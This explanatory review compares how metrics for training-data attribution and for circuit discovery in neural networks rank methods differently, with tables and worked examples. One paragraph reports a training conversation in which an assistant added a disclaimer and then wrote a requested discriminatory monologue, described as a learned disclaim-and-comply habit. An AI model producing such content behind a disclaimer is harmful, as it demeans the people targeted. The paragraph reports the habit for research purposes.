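At a subset fraction of 0.5, the LDS adds up the scores of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for each subset, while the brittleness test uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose ten training examples each raise a query's output by 5, 5,000 others each raise it by 0.2, and 5,000 more each lower it by 0.2. Method A scores the ten correctly and gives every other example zero. Method B scores the other 10,000 correctly and gives the ten zero. Over random half-size subsets, the summed scores have a Pearson correlation with the true totals of 0.62 for method A and 0.78 for method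 B. Deleting the ten top-scored examples lowers the output by 50 for method A and by 2 for method B.

This explanation assumes that SOURCE's scores came from the same number of models in both tests, because the exception appeared with ten-model ensembles. TRAK's ensembles may also have had an advantage on the LDS because they use models trained on random halves of the dataset.

Changing the subset fraction had little effect on how the methods ranked. Every method's score dropped sharply in the leave-one-out test, which Bae and colleagues interpret as a limitation of leave-one-out tests. The noise calculations of Vary and colleagues agree with this interpretation.

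The amount of training can also change the ranking, even under the same metric. When Bae and colleagues stopped training after three epochs on two datasets with deliberately corrupted targets or labels, influence functions had a lower LDS than TracIn, although they had done better on models trained close to convergence. So if two papers use different metrics and rank these methods differently, the metric may not be the reason.

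### Retraining or one extra step

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* reports a clearer reversal for GPT-2 small trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. The paper's tail-patch scores measure the effect of taking one extra training step on the 128 top-scored examples for each query.

| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54% |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77% |
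| LoGRA | 0.114 | 6.34% |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 4.66% |

EK-FAC ranks first by LDS but third by tail-patch score. The paper's own technique learns how much weight to give each group of the model's parameters. Adding it to each method raised all eight scores but left both rankings unchanged, so the two metrics rank the methods differently with or without it.

The LDS uses scores for all 232,585 training examples and measures the effect of retraining, while the tail-patch score uses 128 examples and measures the effect of one training step. The shorter training can't fully explain why the rankings differ, because TracIn, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature, came last on the tail-patch score. In theory, a single step should favour such a method, since curvature has little effect over one step.

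An evaluator could separate the two differences by deleting each method's top 128 examples and retraining. If EK-FAC did best, the reversal would probably be due to the change from retraining to one extra step. If TRAK did best again, the reversal would probably be due to TRAK ranking the most influential examples better.

This result also weakens the case for using the tail-patch score in place of the LDS on large models. Li and colleagues found that the two metrics rose together on GPT-2 small, but each point in their comparison is one configuration of a method. The metrics can rank several configurations of the same method similarly even if they rank two different methods in opposite orders.

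### When retraining tests agree

Li and colleagues also report a case where two metrics rank the methods the same way. At their highest-storage settings, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343 and LoGRA had 0.312. LoRIF also came first in their leave-one-out test on a small dataset. That test took 2,550 training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods' correlations did not overlap.

They then deleted examples from the full dataset for ten queries, retraining with three seeds each time. The table shows the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the query's text. Deleting the top-scored examples should raise perplexity, and deleting the lowest-scored ones should lower it.

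| Examples deleted | Top-scored: LoRIF | Top-scored: LoGRA | Lowest-scored: LoRIF | Lowest-scored: LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

LoGRA has the larger effect in one comparison, where the top 128 examples are deleted, but the confidence interval for the difference easily includes zero. Deleting top-scored examples gives a clear difference between the methods only when 25% are deleted. Deleting the lowest-scored examples gives a clear difference at every deletion size except the smallest.

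The agreement covers only two closely related methods. LoRIF is a version of LoGRA that compresses gradients further and uses the saved space to keep more dimensions. If its main advantage is a more accurate estimate of the same quantity, it should outperform LoGRA on most tests of that quantity. Methods that estimate different quantities are more likely to change rank from one metric to another.

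### Relevant text and influential text

People who ask which training documents taught a model a fact may expect documents that state it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Chang and colleagues, tests this kind of *fact tracing*. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), influential examples can support an answer without stating the fact, by strengthening the model's expectations about the people and relations involved. For example, biographies of other people could teach the model to answer a question about a scientist's birthplace with a city. A test that counts only passages stating the fact as correct would mark these biographies as errors even if they changed the model's answer.

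Li and colleagues measured relevance and influence separately on OLMo-3-7B. For relevance, they used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how relevant each method's top training example was to the query, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). For influence, they used the tail-patch score.

| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99% |
| RepSim | 2.83 | 0.14% |
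| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.55% |

RepSim, which looks for similar internal representations, beats LoGRA on relevance, but its tail-patch score, which measures influence, is about a quarter of LoGRA's. LoGRA's top examples were sometimes plainly irrelevant, such as a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password retrieved for a question about a group of matrices. LoRIF does best on both measures, so a method can find influential examples without giving up relevance.

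In another case, LoRIF and LoGRA both gave top scores for many sensitive queries to a training conversation that had little obvious connection to them. In that conversation, the assistant added a disclaimer and then wrote the discriminatory monologue it was asked for. One of the queries was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse. RepSim did not retrieve the conversation. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and complying. They searched for examples that only the gradient methods found, so this case doesn't show how common such examples are.

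Relevance is the better measure for someone who needs a source to support an answer, because a biography of the wrong scientist is useless as evidence. Influence matters more for someone trying to change the model's behaviour, but the tail-patch score measures only short-term influence and may favour gradient methods.

### Planted examples and small training sets

Tailor and colleagues ran two tests besides the brittleness test. In the first, they planted a *backdoor* in CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 50 images from each class and relabelling them as the next class. The trained network then misclassified nearly every test image that had the pattern. For each such image, an attribution method had to find the 50 planted images responsible. In the second test, coreset selection, they trained a new network on only the 500 top-scored images, 1% of the dataset.

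InfoLoss and InfoGain both use the network's uncertainty about a query to select training images. InfoLoss selects the images whose removal would increase that uncertainty most, and InfoGain selects the images that would reduce it most if the network trained on them alone.

| Method | Brittleness test | Share of planted images in the top 50 | Accuracy after training on 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
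| InfoLoss | Among the best | 1.000 | Well below InfoGain |
| InfoGain | Among the best | 0.974 | 35.3% |
| TRAK | Close to the best | 0.009 | 15.7% |
| EK-FAC | Behind TRAK | 0.058 | 23.2% |
| RepSim | Behind TRAK | 0.985 | Below random |
| Random | Baseline | 0.011 | 30.8% |

TRAK was the strongest of the existing methods at flipping predictions. But it was no better than random at finding the planted images, while RepSim found almost all of them.

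The planted images are the correct answer only as a group. Removing one of 50 images with the same pattern probably changes almost nothing, so even exact leave-one-out scores could miss them. A random half of the dataset still contains about 25 of them, which may be enough for the backdoor to work, so a method could do well on the LDS without finding the planted images. Gradient methods may have a further problem, because the gradient of an example's loss is close to zero once the network has learned to fit that example.

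The order of InfoLoss and InfoGain also depends on the metric. InfoLoss is slightly better at finding the planted images, but InfoGain is much better at building a small training set. This resembles the difference between deletion and insertion for pixels. The images whose removal harms a prediction most don't necessarily make a good training set together.

All four existing methods did worse than random at coreset selection. Much of this was due to class imbalance, because averaging scores over many queries can fill the small training set with images from a few classes. When Tailor and colleagues added a rule after scoring that required equal numbers of images from each class, the existing methods improved substantially. The strongest often overtook InfoLoss, but none overtook InfoGain.

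Methods can also rank differently on the LDS than on another practical task, finding wrong labels. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, TRAK initially beat TracIn on both for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With learned weights, the two methods had similar LDS scores (0.233 for TRAK and 0.239 for TracIn), but TRAK was still better at detecting wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.615. Detecting wrong labels uses each training example's influence on itself, while the LDS uses its influence on other images, so an improvement in one may not carry over fully to the other.

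### Choosing the output for image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps, so it isn't obvious which output an attribution method should differentiate. TRAK has two successors that answer this differently. For D-TRAK, Zheng and colleagues tried a range of output functions, while the developers of DAS derived one from the way diffusion models train. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* gives the LDS for all three on four image datasets:

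| Method | ArtBench-2 | Naruto | SB-Pokemon | CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.184 | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.085 |
| D-TRAK | 0.227 | 0.168 | 0.339 | 0.102 |
| DAS | 0.305 | 0.187 | 0.336 | 0.127 |

D-TRAK, which was developed by trial and error, beat TRAK on every dataset. On SB-Pokemon, it more than tripled TRAK's score and matched DAS. If a choice with no derivation scores well on the LDS, the theory may be missing something, or the choice may suit this test. A second metric can help distinguish these explanations, as long as nobody used it to make the choice.

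The same paper also tested D-TRAK on pictures generated from prompts that combined a style, a subject (a Pokémon) and a background, and checked how many of the top ten training images matched each part. Without learned weights, 65% matched the style and 22% the subject. With weights learned for subjects, the shares were 36% and 52%. With weights learned for styles, they were 82% and 17%. In all three versions, at least 96% of the images matched some part of the prompt, so a single overall score would not show these differences. The best version depends on whether someone wants to trace the style or the subject.

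### Settings that decide the order

A method's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. Using gradients from the model after five epochs of training worked best for a small network on handwritten digits but poorly for a ResNet-9 on photographs.

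The settings also interact. Park and colleagues were puzzled that TRAK's LDS fell when it kept more dimensions of each gradient. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping that was too low. With better damping, keeping more dimensions raised the LDS. They measured only the LDS, so their study doesn't show that tuning reverses rankings between metrics. But most benchmarks reuse the settings from the original papers, so they may be comparing how well those settings suit a new dataset.

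In experiments by Li and colleagues on GPT-2 small, LoGRA beat TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, whenever both kept the same number of dimensions. With the most dimensions tested, LoGRA scored 0.312 and TrackStar 0.262. With a quarter as many, LoGRA scored 0.214, so an evaluator who ran LoGRA with the smaller number and TrackStar with the larger would have ranked TrackStar higher.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. EK-FAC has an LDS of 0.151 in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* and 0.394 in later work by Li and colleagues, although both used GPT-2 small and the same text. Differences in implementation or settings are a more likely explanation than retraining noise. Noise would lower all methods' scores by about the same proportion, but a plain comparison of gradients scored almost the same in the two papers, at 0.063 and 0.058.

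Tuning takes a lot of compute because every LDS measurement requires retraining many models. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping without retraining, and it worked well in their tests on several datasets. Evaluators need to tune the baselines with the same procedure they use for the new method.

### Restricting the candidates

Tailor and colleagues let methods choose only training images with the same label as the query, while Bae and colleagues ran the brittleness test without this restriction. The restriction can reverse a ranking. Suppose that method A always picks images with the query's label but fails to find the most influential ones, so each of its top ten lowers the output by 1 when deleted. Four of method B's top ten have the query's label and lower the output by 2 each, while the other six come from other classes and have no effect. If the effects add up, A ranks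 first without the restriction, lowering the output by 10 to B's 8. With the restriction, B replaces those six with images that have the query's label, and if these also lower the output by 2 each, B ranks first with 20 to A's 10.

| Candidates | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 10 | 8 |
| Same class only | 10 | 20 |

The restriction removes method B's mistakes. It is reasonable for testing how well methods rank images within a class, but it overstates how well method B would do for someone searching the whole dataset.

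The backdoor test also seems to have searched only one class. Choosing 50 images at random should find 1% of the planted images among the 5,000 in one class, but only 0.1% among all 50,000, and the random baseline found 1.1%. RepSim's near-perfect result may not hold across the whole dataset, which would be harder to search.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | What changes the order | Likely cause |
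|---|---|---|
| SOURCE and its rivals on CIFAR-10 | LDS or deleting top-scored examples | Whole ranking or top of the ranking |
| EK-FAC and TRAK on GPT-2 small | LDS or tail-patch score | Top of the ranking, target quantity, or both |
| RepSim and LoGRA on OLMo-3-7B | Relevance or tail-patch score | Different target quantities |
| TRAK and RepSim on CIFAR-10 | Flipping predictions or finding planted images | Different target quantities |
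| InfoLoss and InfoGain on CIFAR-10 | Finding planted images or building a training set | Different target quantities |
| LoRIF and LoGRA on GPT-2 small | Deleting 128 examples or more | Noise |
| D-TRAK and DAS on SB-Pokemon | Learned weights or none | Noise |
| LoGRA and TrackStar on GPT-2 small | Number of dimensions kept | Tuning |

D-TRAK scores 0.003 higher than DAS without learned weights and 0.011 lower with them. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.01, so neither ranking is certain.

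More queries and training runs can resolve ranking changes caused by noise, and tuning the methods equally can resolve those caused by settings. Neither will resolve changes that occur because the metrics target different quantities. Both rankings can then be correct, and someone still has to decide which quantity matters.

### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge training-data attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They don't suggest simply reusing the most influential examples, because a document may add little once the model has learned what it teaches, and one that has had little influence so far may become useful later.

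Instead, they want attribution to reveal general properties of useful data. A ranking of documents applies to one training run, but developers can test a property on new data and other models. The proposed test has four steps:

1. Use attribution to find influential data and suggest what makes it useful.
2. Turn that property into a rule for selecting data.
3. Apply the rule to a new collection of text and train a model on the result.
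4. Compare the model with others whose developers chose the data by cheaper methods, giving every method the same total computing budget, including the cost of the attribution.

Matlin and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest using open testbeds such as DATE-LM to compare attribution-based rules with selectors that need less compute. They say their position fails if attribution-based rules can't beat those selectors when both use the same total compute.

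Matlin and colleagues cite a study in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to reduce toxic output from a small language model. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual tokens and penalising the most harmful ones during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. The measured usefulness of the scores therefore depends partly on how developers use them. Matlin and colleagues add that the result doesn't yet show whether the method works on a different collection of text, or beats a classifier that needs little compute once the compute for attribution is counted.

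The main objection is that usefulness and causal accuracy are different aims. A filter that needs little compute could choose excellent training data without identifying which documents caused any particular answer. Conversely, TRAK's top-scored images made a very poor small training set, but deleting them changed predictions, as deleting images with high causal scores should. Bae and colleagues also doubt that predicting the results of retraining more accurately will always help with practical tasks.

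Matlin and colleagues accept much of this. They list past contribution and future usefulness as separate claims that need separate evidence, and say that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Their test suits developers who are choosing data, and it guards against methods that score better on the LDS without helping anyone. But a publisher who asks how much its articles contributed to a model needs an estimate of what would have happened without them, even if that estimate doesn't help train the next model.

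## Component rankings that change with the metric

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is the gradient method that Syed and colleagues tested on the docstring task. It estimates how a model's loss would change if one edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt.

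As with saturated pixels, the gradient on the clean prompt can be close to zero even when the edge matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called *EAP-IG*. It mixes the word embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in five proportions, from one-fifth clean to fully clean, and replaces ∇_v L with the average gradient over the five mixtures. EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

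### Six tasks and a greedy search

A list of edge scores is not yet a circuit, because the highest-scored edges often include some that lead nowhere. Hanna and colleagues built their circuits backwards from the output:

1. Start with the model's output as the only node.
2. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, along with the component it comes from.
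3. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.
4. Delete any component left without incoming edges, since all its input would be corrupted.

They tried values of n from 30 to 1,000, and up to 2,000 for difficult tasks. They measured each circuit's normalised faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. For comparison, they built circuits from exact patching of single edges.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Clean prompt and expected answer | Corrupted prompt | Faithfulness |
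|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | A third name replaces the second "John" | Exact patching passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | "man" replaces "nurse" | All pass 0.8; exact patching is ahead up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or more) | The first year ends in 01 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
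| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | Another capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "key" replaces "keys" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | A word from another category | EAP is only halfway to 1 with 2,000 edges |

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG's circuits were also more faithful wherever the two methods visibly differed, although these tests used only 100 examples per task.

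EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it gave too low a score to one edge the task needs, from the word embeddings to the first MLP block. Many of the attention heads it chose had no incoming edges, and at 100 and 200 edges, step 4 deleted the entire circuit. The faithfulness test therefore measures how well the scores work with a particular search procedure, and a method that scores most edges well can still fail because one edge is missing.

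A simpler method, which averages the gradients from just the clean and corrupted prompts, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's advantage may therefore come from using gradients from more than the clean prompt, and little from following the path between the two prompts.

### All edges or the top ones

Hanna and colleagues also compared both sets of scores with the exact effects of patching single edges, and the results conflict:

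- EAP-IG had the higher Pearson correlation with the exact effects on every task, always above 0.8.
- EAP had the higher Kendall correlation when they ranked all edges by absolute score.
- EAP-IG's top n edges generally had more in common with the top n under exact patching only when n was below about 50.
- Neither method had consistently smaller errors.

All of these can be true because most edges have little effect. Suppose a model has ten edges. Two have effects of 10 and 8, and the other eight have effects ranging from 0.8 down to 0.1. Method A scores the two large edges correctly but ranks the eight small ones in reverse order. Method B scores every edge correctly except the largest, which it scores as zero.

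| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Kendall correlation | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| True top two edges found in its top two | 2 | 1 |
| True top five edges found in its top five | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the total effect in its top two edges | 83% | 41% |

Method A behaves like EAP-IG and method B like EAP. Kendall correlation counts every pair of edges equally, and 28 of the 45 pairs here contain only small edges. The imbalance is far greater in GPT-2 small, whose 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Only 0.3% of those include at least one of the top 50 edges, so a method could misplace all 50 with little effect on its Kendall correlation.

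Agreement among the top edges matters more for finding circuits. Pearson correlation also gives more weight to large effects, but a few edges with very large effects can dominate it, so it may be a poor measure of agreement on the next few hundred edges that a circuit needs.

### One edge at a time or many together

Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate, produced the best circuits on IOI and gender bias but not on hypernymy. There, a version of EAP-IG that measures loss by KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and neither of the circuits from exact patching came close to matching it.

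*MIB* reports a similar pattern. On IOI in GPT-2, exact edge patching had the best circuit-model distance (CMD), 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49, while EAP-IG scored 0.02. In the model with a known circuit built in, exact patching identified the circuit's edges with an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores.

The benchmark paper gives two possible reasons for exact patching's low score. Exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, while a circuit test corrupts many edges together. Using too few examples would normally push an AUC towards 0.5, so it can't easily explain a score as low as 0.28.

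In the three-unit example, exact single effects can lead to a better or worse circuit than average marginal effects, depending on the circuit's size. Patching one unit at a time gives leave-one-out scores of (0, 0, 0.4) for a, b and c. A circuit with only the top-scored unit, c, recovers 0.4 of the full 1.4, or 29%. The average marginal effects are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so a one-unit circuit built from them contains a or b and recovers 71%. A two-unit circuit built from the leave-one-out scores contains c and either a or b and recovers everything, while one built from the averages contains a and b and still recovers 71%.

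EAP-IG may have an advantage here unrelated to accuracy. It mixes the two prompts, which changes every activation together, so its gradients come from a partly corrupted model. A circuit test also runs a partly corrupted model, where redundant edges that seem useless on the clean prompt can matter. This would help explain the hypernymy result, but Hanna and colleagues didn't test it. They suggest another possibility, that the KL version left out important components that hurt performance on the task.

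Considering edges jointly doesn't guarantee a better result either. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a method that learns which edges to keep by ablating many at once, did not rank first on *MIB*.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Before this study, researchers often judged discovery methods by how many components the resulting circuits shared with one worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's components. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%.

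A circuit can include the right components without the right connections between them, and overlap gives important and trivial edges equal weight. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but EAP's was far less faithful.

Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. To check this, Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, including three variants of the original six. Component overlap (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit) correlated at 0.86 with faithfulness on the other task. But this correlation depends heavily on pairs of circuits that share almost none or almost all of their components.

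Intermediate overlap values were much less informative. The circuits for hypernymy and for capitals had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. A symmetric measure of overlap can't predict both results, because it has the same value in each direction. Hanna and colleagues also tried a one-way measure, the share of one circuit that the other contains, but it made hypernymy and greater-than look more alike than they were.

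Overlap can also depend more on the discovery method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with *relevance patching* (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total score from layer to layer. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

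Overlap with a hand-built circuit is still useful because faithfulness can't show whether a circuit leaves out a redundant component. If the hand-built circuit is complete, comparing a new circuit with it can reveal what is missing. Overlap and faithfulness also sometimes agree. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG recovered the hand-built circuit better than EAP did and found more faithful circuits.

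### Signed and absolute effects

*MIB*'s two metrics can also rank methods differently. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs, while CMD measures how close it is to the full model, so a method that misjudges harmful edges can score well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose that four edges have effects of 5, 3, 1 and −4 that simply add up, so the full model scores 5. Method A gets the size of every effect right but gives the harmful edge a positive sign. Method B gets every sign right but scores the harmful edge as −0.5. Each method builds a circuit from its three top-scored edges:

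| Method | True effects of chosen edges | Circuit's score | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, −4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Method B performs better, but method A is closer to the full model. The result is the same whether the evaluator chooses edges by signed or absolute score.

Arad and colleagues list both metrics for *MIB*'s methods and for entries to a 2025 competition that used the benchmark. Some rankings clearly reverse from one metric to the other. NAP-IG, in the table below, applies integrated gradients to whole components and adds all of each chosen component's outgoing edges to the circuit.

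| Task and model | Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | EAP | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Exact edge patching | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | EAP | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | NAP-IG | 0.33 | 1.87 |

*MIB* concludes that circuits made of whole components do poorly on both metrics. That is true in most settings, but NAP-IG had the highest CPR of any method on multiple-choice questions in both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2.

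The choice of metric also changes how convincingly EAP-IG beats EAP. By CPR, EAP-IG won in all 11 combinations of model and task. By CMD, it won in four, tied in four and lost in three. *MIB* reports that EAP-IG has the best average on both metrics. On the published CMD figures, its lead over EAP comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5, and without that setting EAP would be slightly ahead. (These comparisons use the version of EAP-IG that mixes prompts and counterfactual values for both methods.)

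The strongest competition entry on CPR was an ensemble that averages the scores of four methods. A team led by Nikankin did especially well on CMD by changing how it chose edges. It discarded edges whose sign varied between samples of the training data, then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest by absolute score. This addresses the conflict between signed and absolute effects. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method appears to depend on the metric. On IOI, however, the two entries' CMD scores differed by only 0.01, too little to rank them.

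Even the way the leaderboard averages results can change a ranking. The leaderboard shows a plain average of a method's scores and a second average taken after passing each score x through 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that no single task dominates. In three settings, a simpler ensemble of three methods had CPR scores of 2.11, 1.88 and 0.79, and EAP-IG had 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16. The ensemble has the higher plain average, 1.59 to 1.55, but EAP-IG has the higher transformed average, 0.821 to 0.816, because the function shrinks differences between high scores more than those between low ones.

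### Consistency and specificity

Faithfulness tests average over many prompts, so they don't show whether a model uses the same components each time. Li and Subramani measured this on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts, and calculated *reuse* as the average share of a prompt's top units that belonged to the circuit. They compared reuse with the *specificity gap*, the extra accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit instead of another task's.

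| Method and units | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| RelP, attention heads and MLP blocks | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| RelP, neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |

The four rows rank in opposite orders on reuse and specificity. A method that ignored the prompt and always returned the same list would have perfect reuse and no specificity. EAP-IG came close to this in the two Gemma 2 models, where MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the attention heads and MLP blocks in its circuits. High reuse is therefore good evidence only alongside a test on other tasks.

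The differences between EAP-IG and RelP are modest, and on neurons they are so small that the order could easily change. The contrast between neurons and larger components is much stronger. It held for both methods, and it held when Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

In one Gemma model, they also tested *sparse features*, which are directions in the model's activations that another network learns to separate. These features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using them didn't resolve the conflict.

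A method may find the correct circuit for a task and still have a low specificity gap, because the model may use the same MLP blocks for many tasks. But someone who wants to disable one behaviour without affecting others still needs units specific to it.

### Scoring edges by the quantity that judges them

The KL version of EAP-IG works for any task because it doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often judge circuits by KL divergence too, so the method optimises the same quantity it is scored on.

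KL divergence also ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each. Corrupting one edge raises the probability of the right answer to 0.7, and corrupting another lowers it to 0.3. Both changes have a KL divergence of about 0.087, although the first edge was harming performance and the second was helping. Scores based on KL divergence are therefore better for testing closeness to the full model than for testing performance.

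The same problem can arise with any output. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by differences in logits or probabilities, which favored the ordinary version of EAP-IG because it uses the same objective. The KL version still found the better circuit on hypernymy, so the method that shares the metric's objective doesn't always do better.

The choice of metric probably matters more for UGS, whose training directly rewards keeping the model's behaviour unchanged. *MIB* found UGS competitive with EAP-IG on CMD but less so on CPR, which it calls unsurprising given what UGS optimises. An evaluator can measure how much a method gains from a metric that matches its objective by scoring edges once with KL divergence and once with the task's own output, then judging each resulting set of circuits by both.

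Zhang and colleagues propose *spectral circuit analysis* (SCA), which scores components without using corrupted prompts. SCA collects gradients with respect to the model's weights for 100 prompts, each in five paraphrases. It averages over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, then finds the main directions that the gradients share within each layer's attention heads or MLP weights. A head scores highly if it contributes strongly to these directions and the gradients in its layer agree across prompts.

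They tested the scores by corrupting the top-ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small and measuring how quickly task performance fell, as in a deletion curve. On the six tasks in their main comparison, SCA matched or beat EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. SCA never used the corrupted activations from the test, so its result can't come from matching the intervention. But it computed its gradients from the same kind of logit or probability difference that the test measured, so SCA and the test still shared part of their objective.

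On IOI, they also checked the rankings against the 26 attention heads in the hand-built circuit. The top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to that circuit, so this test couldn't separate the two methods.
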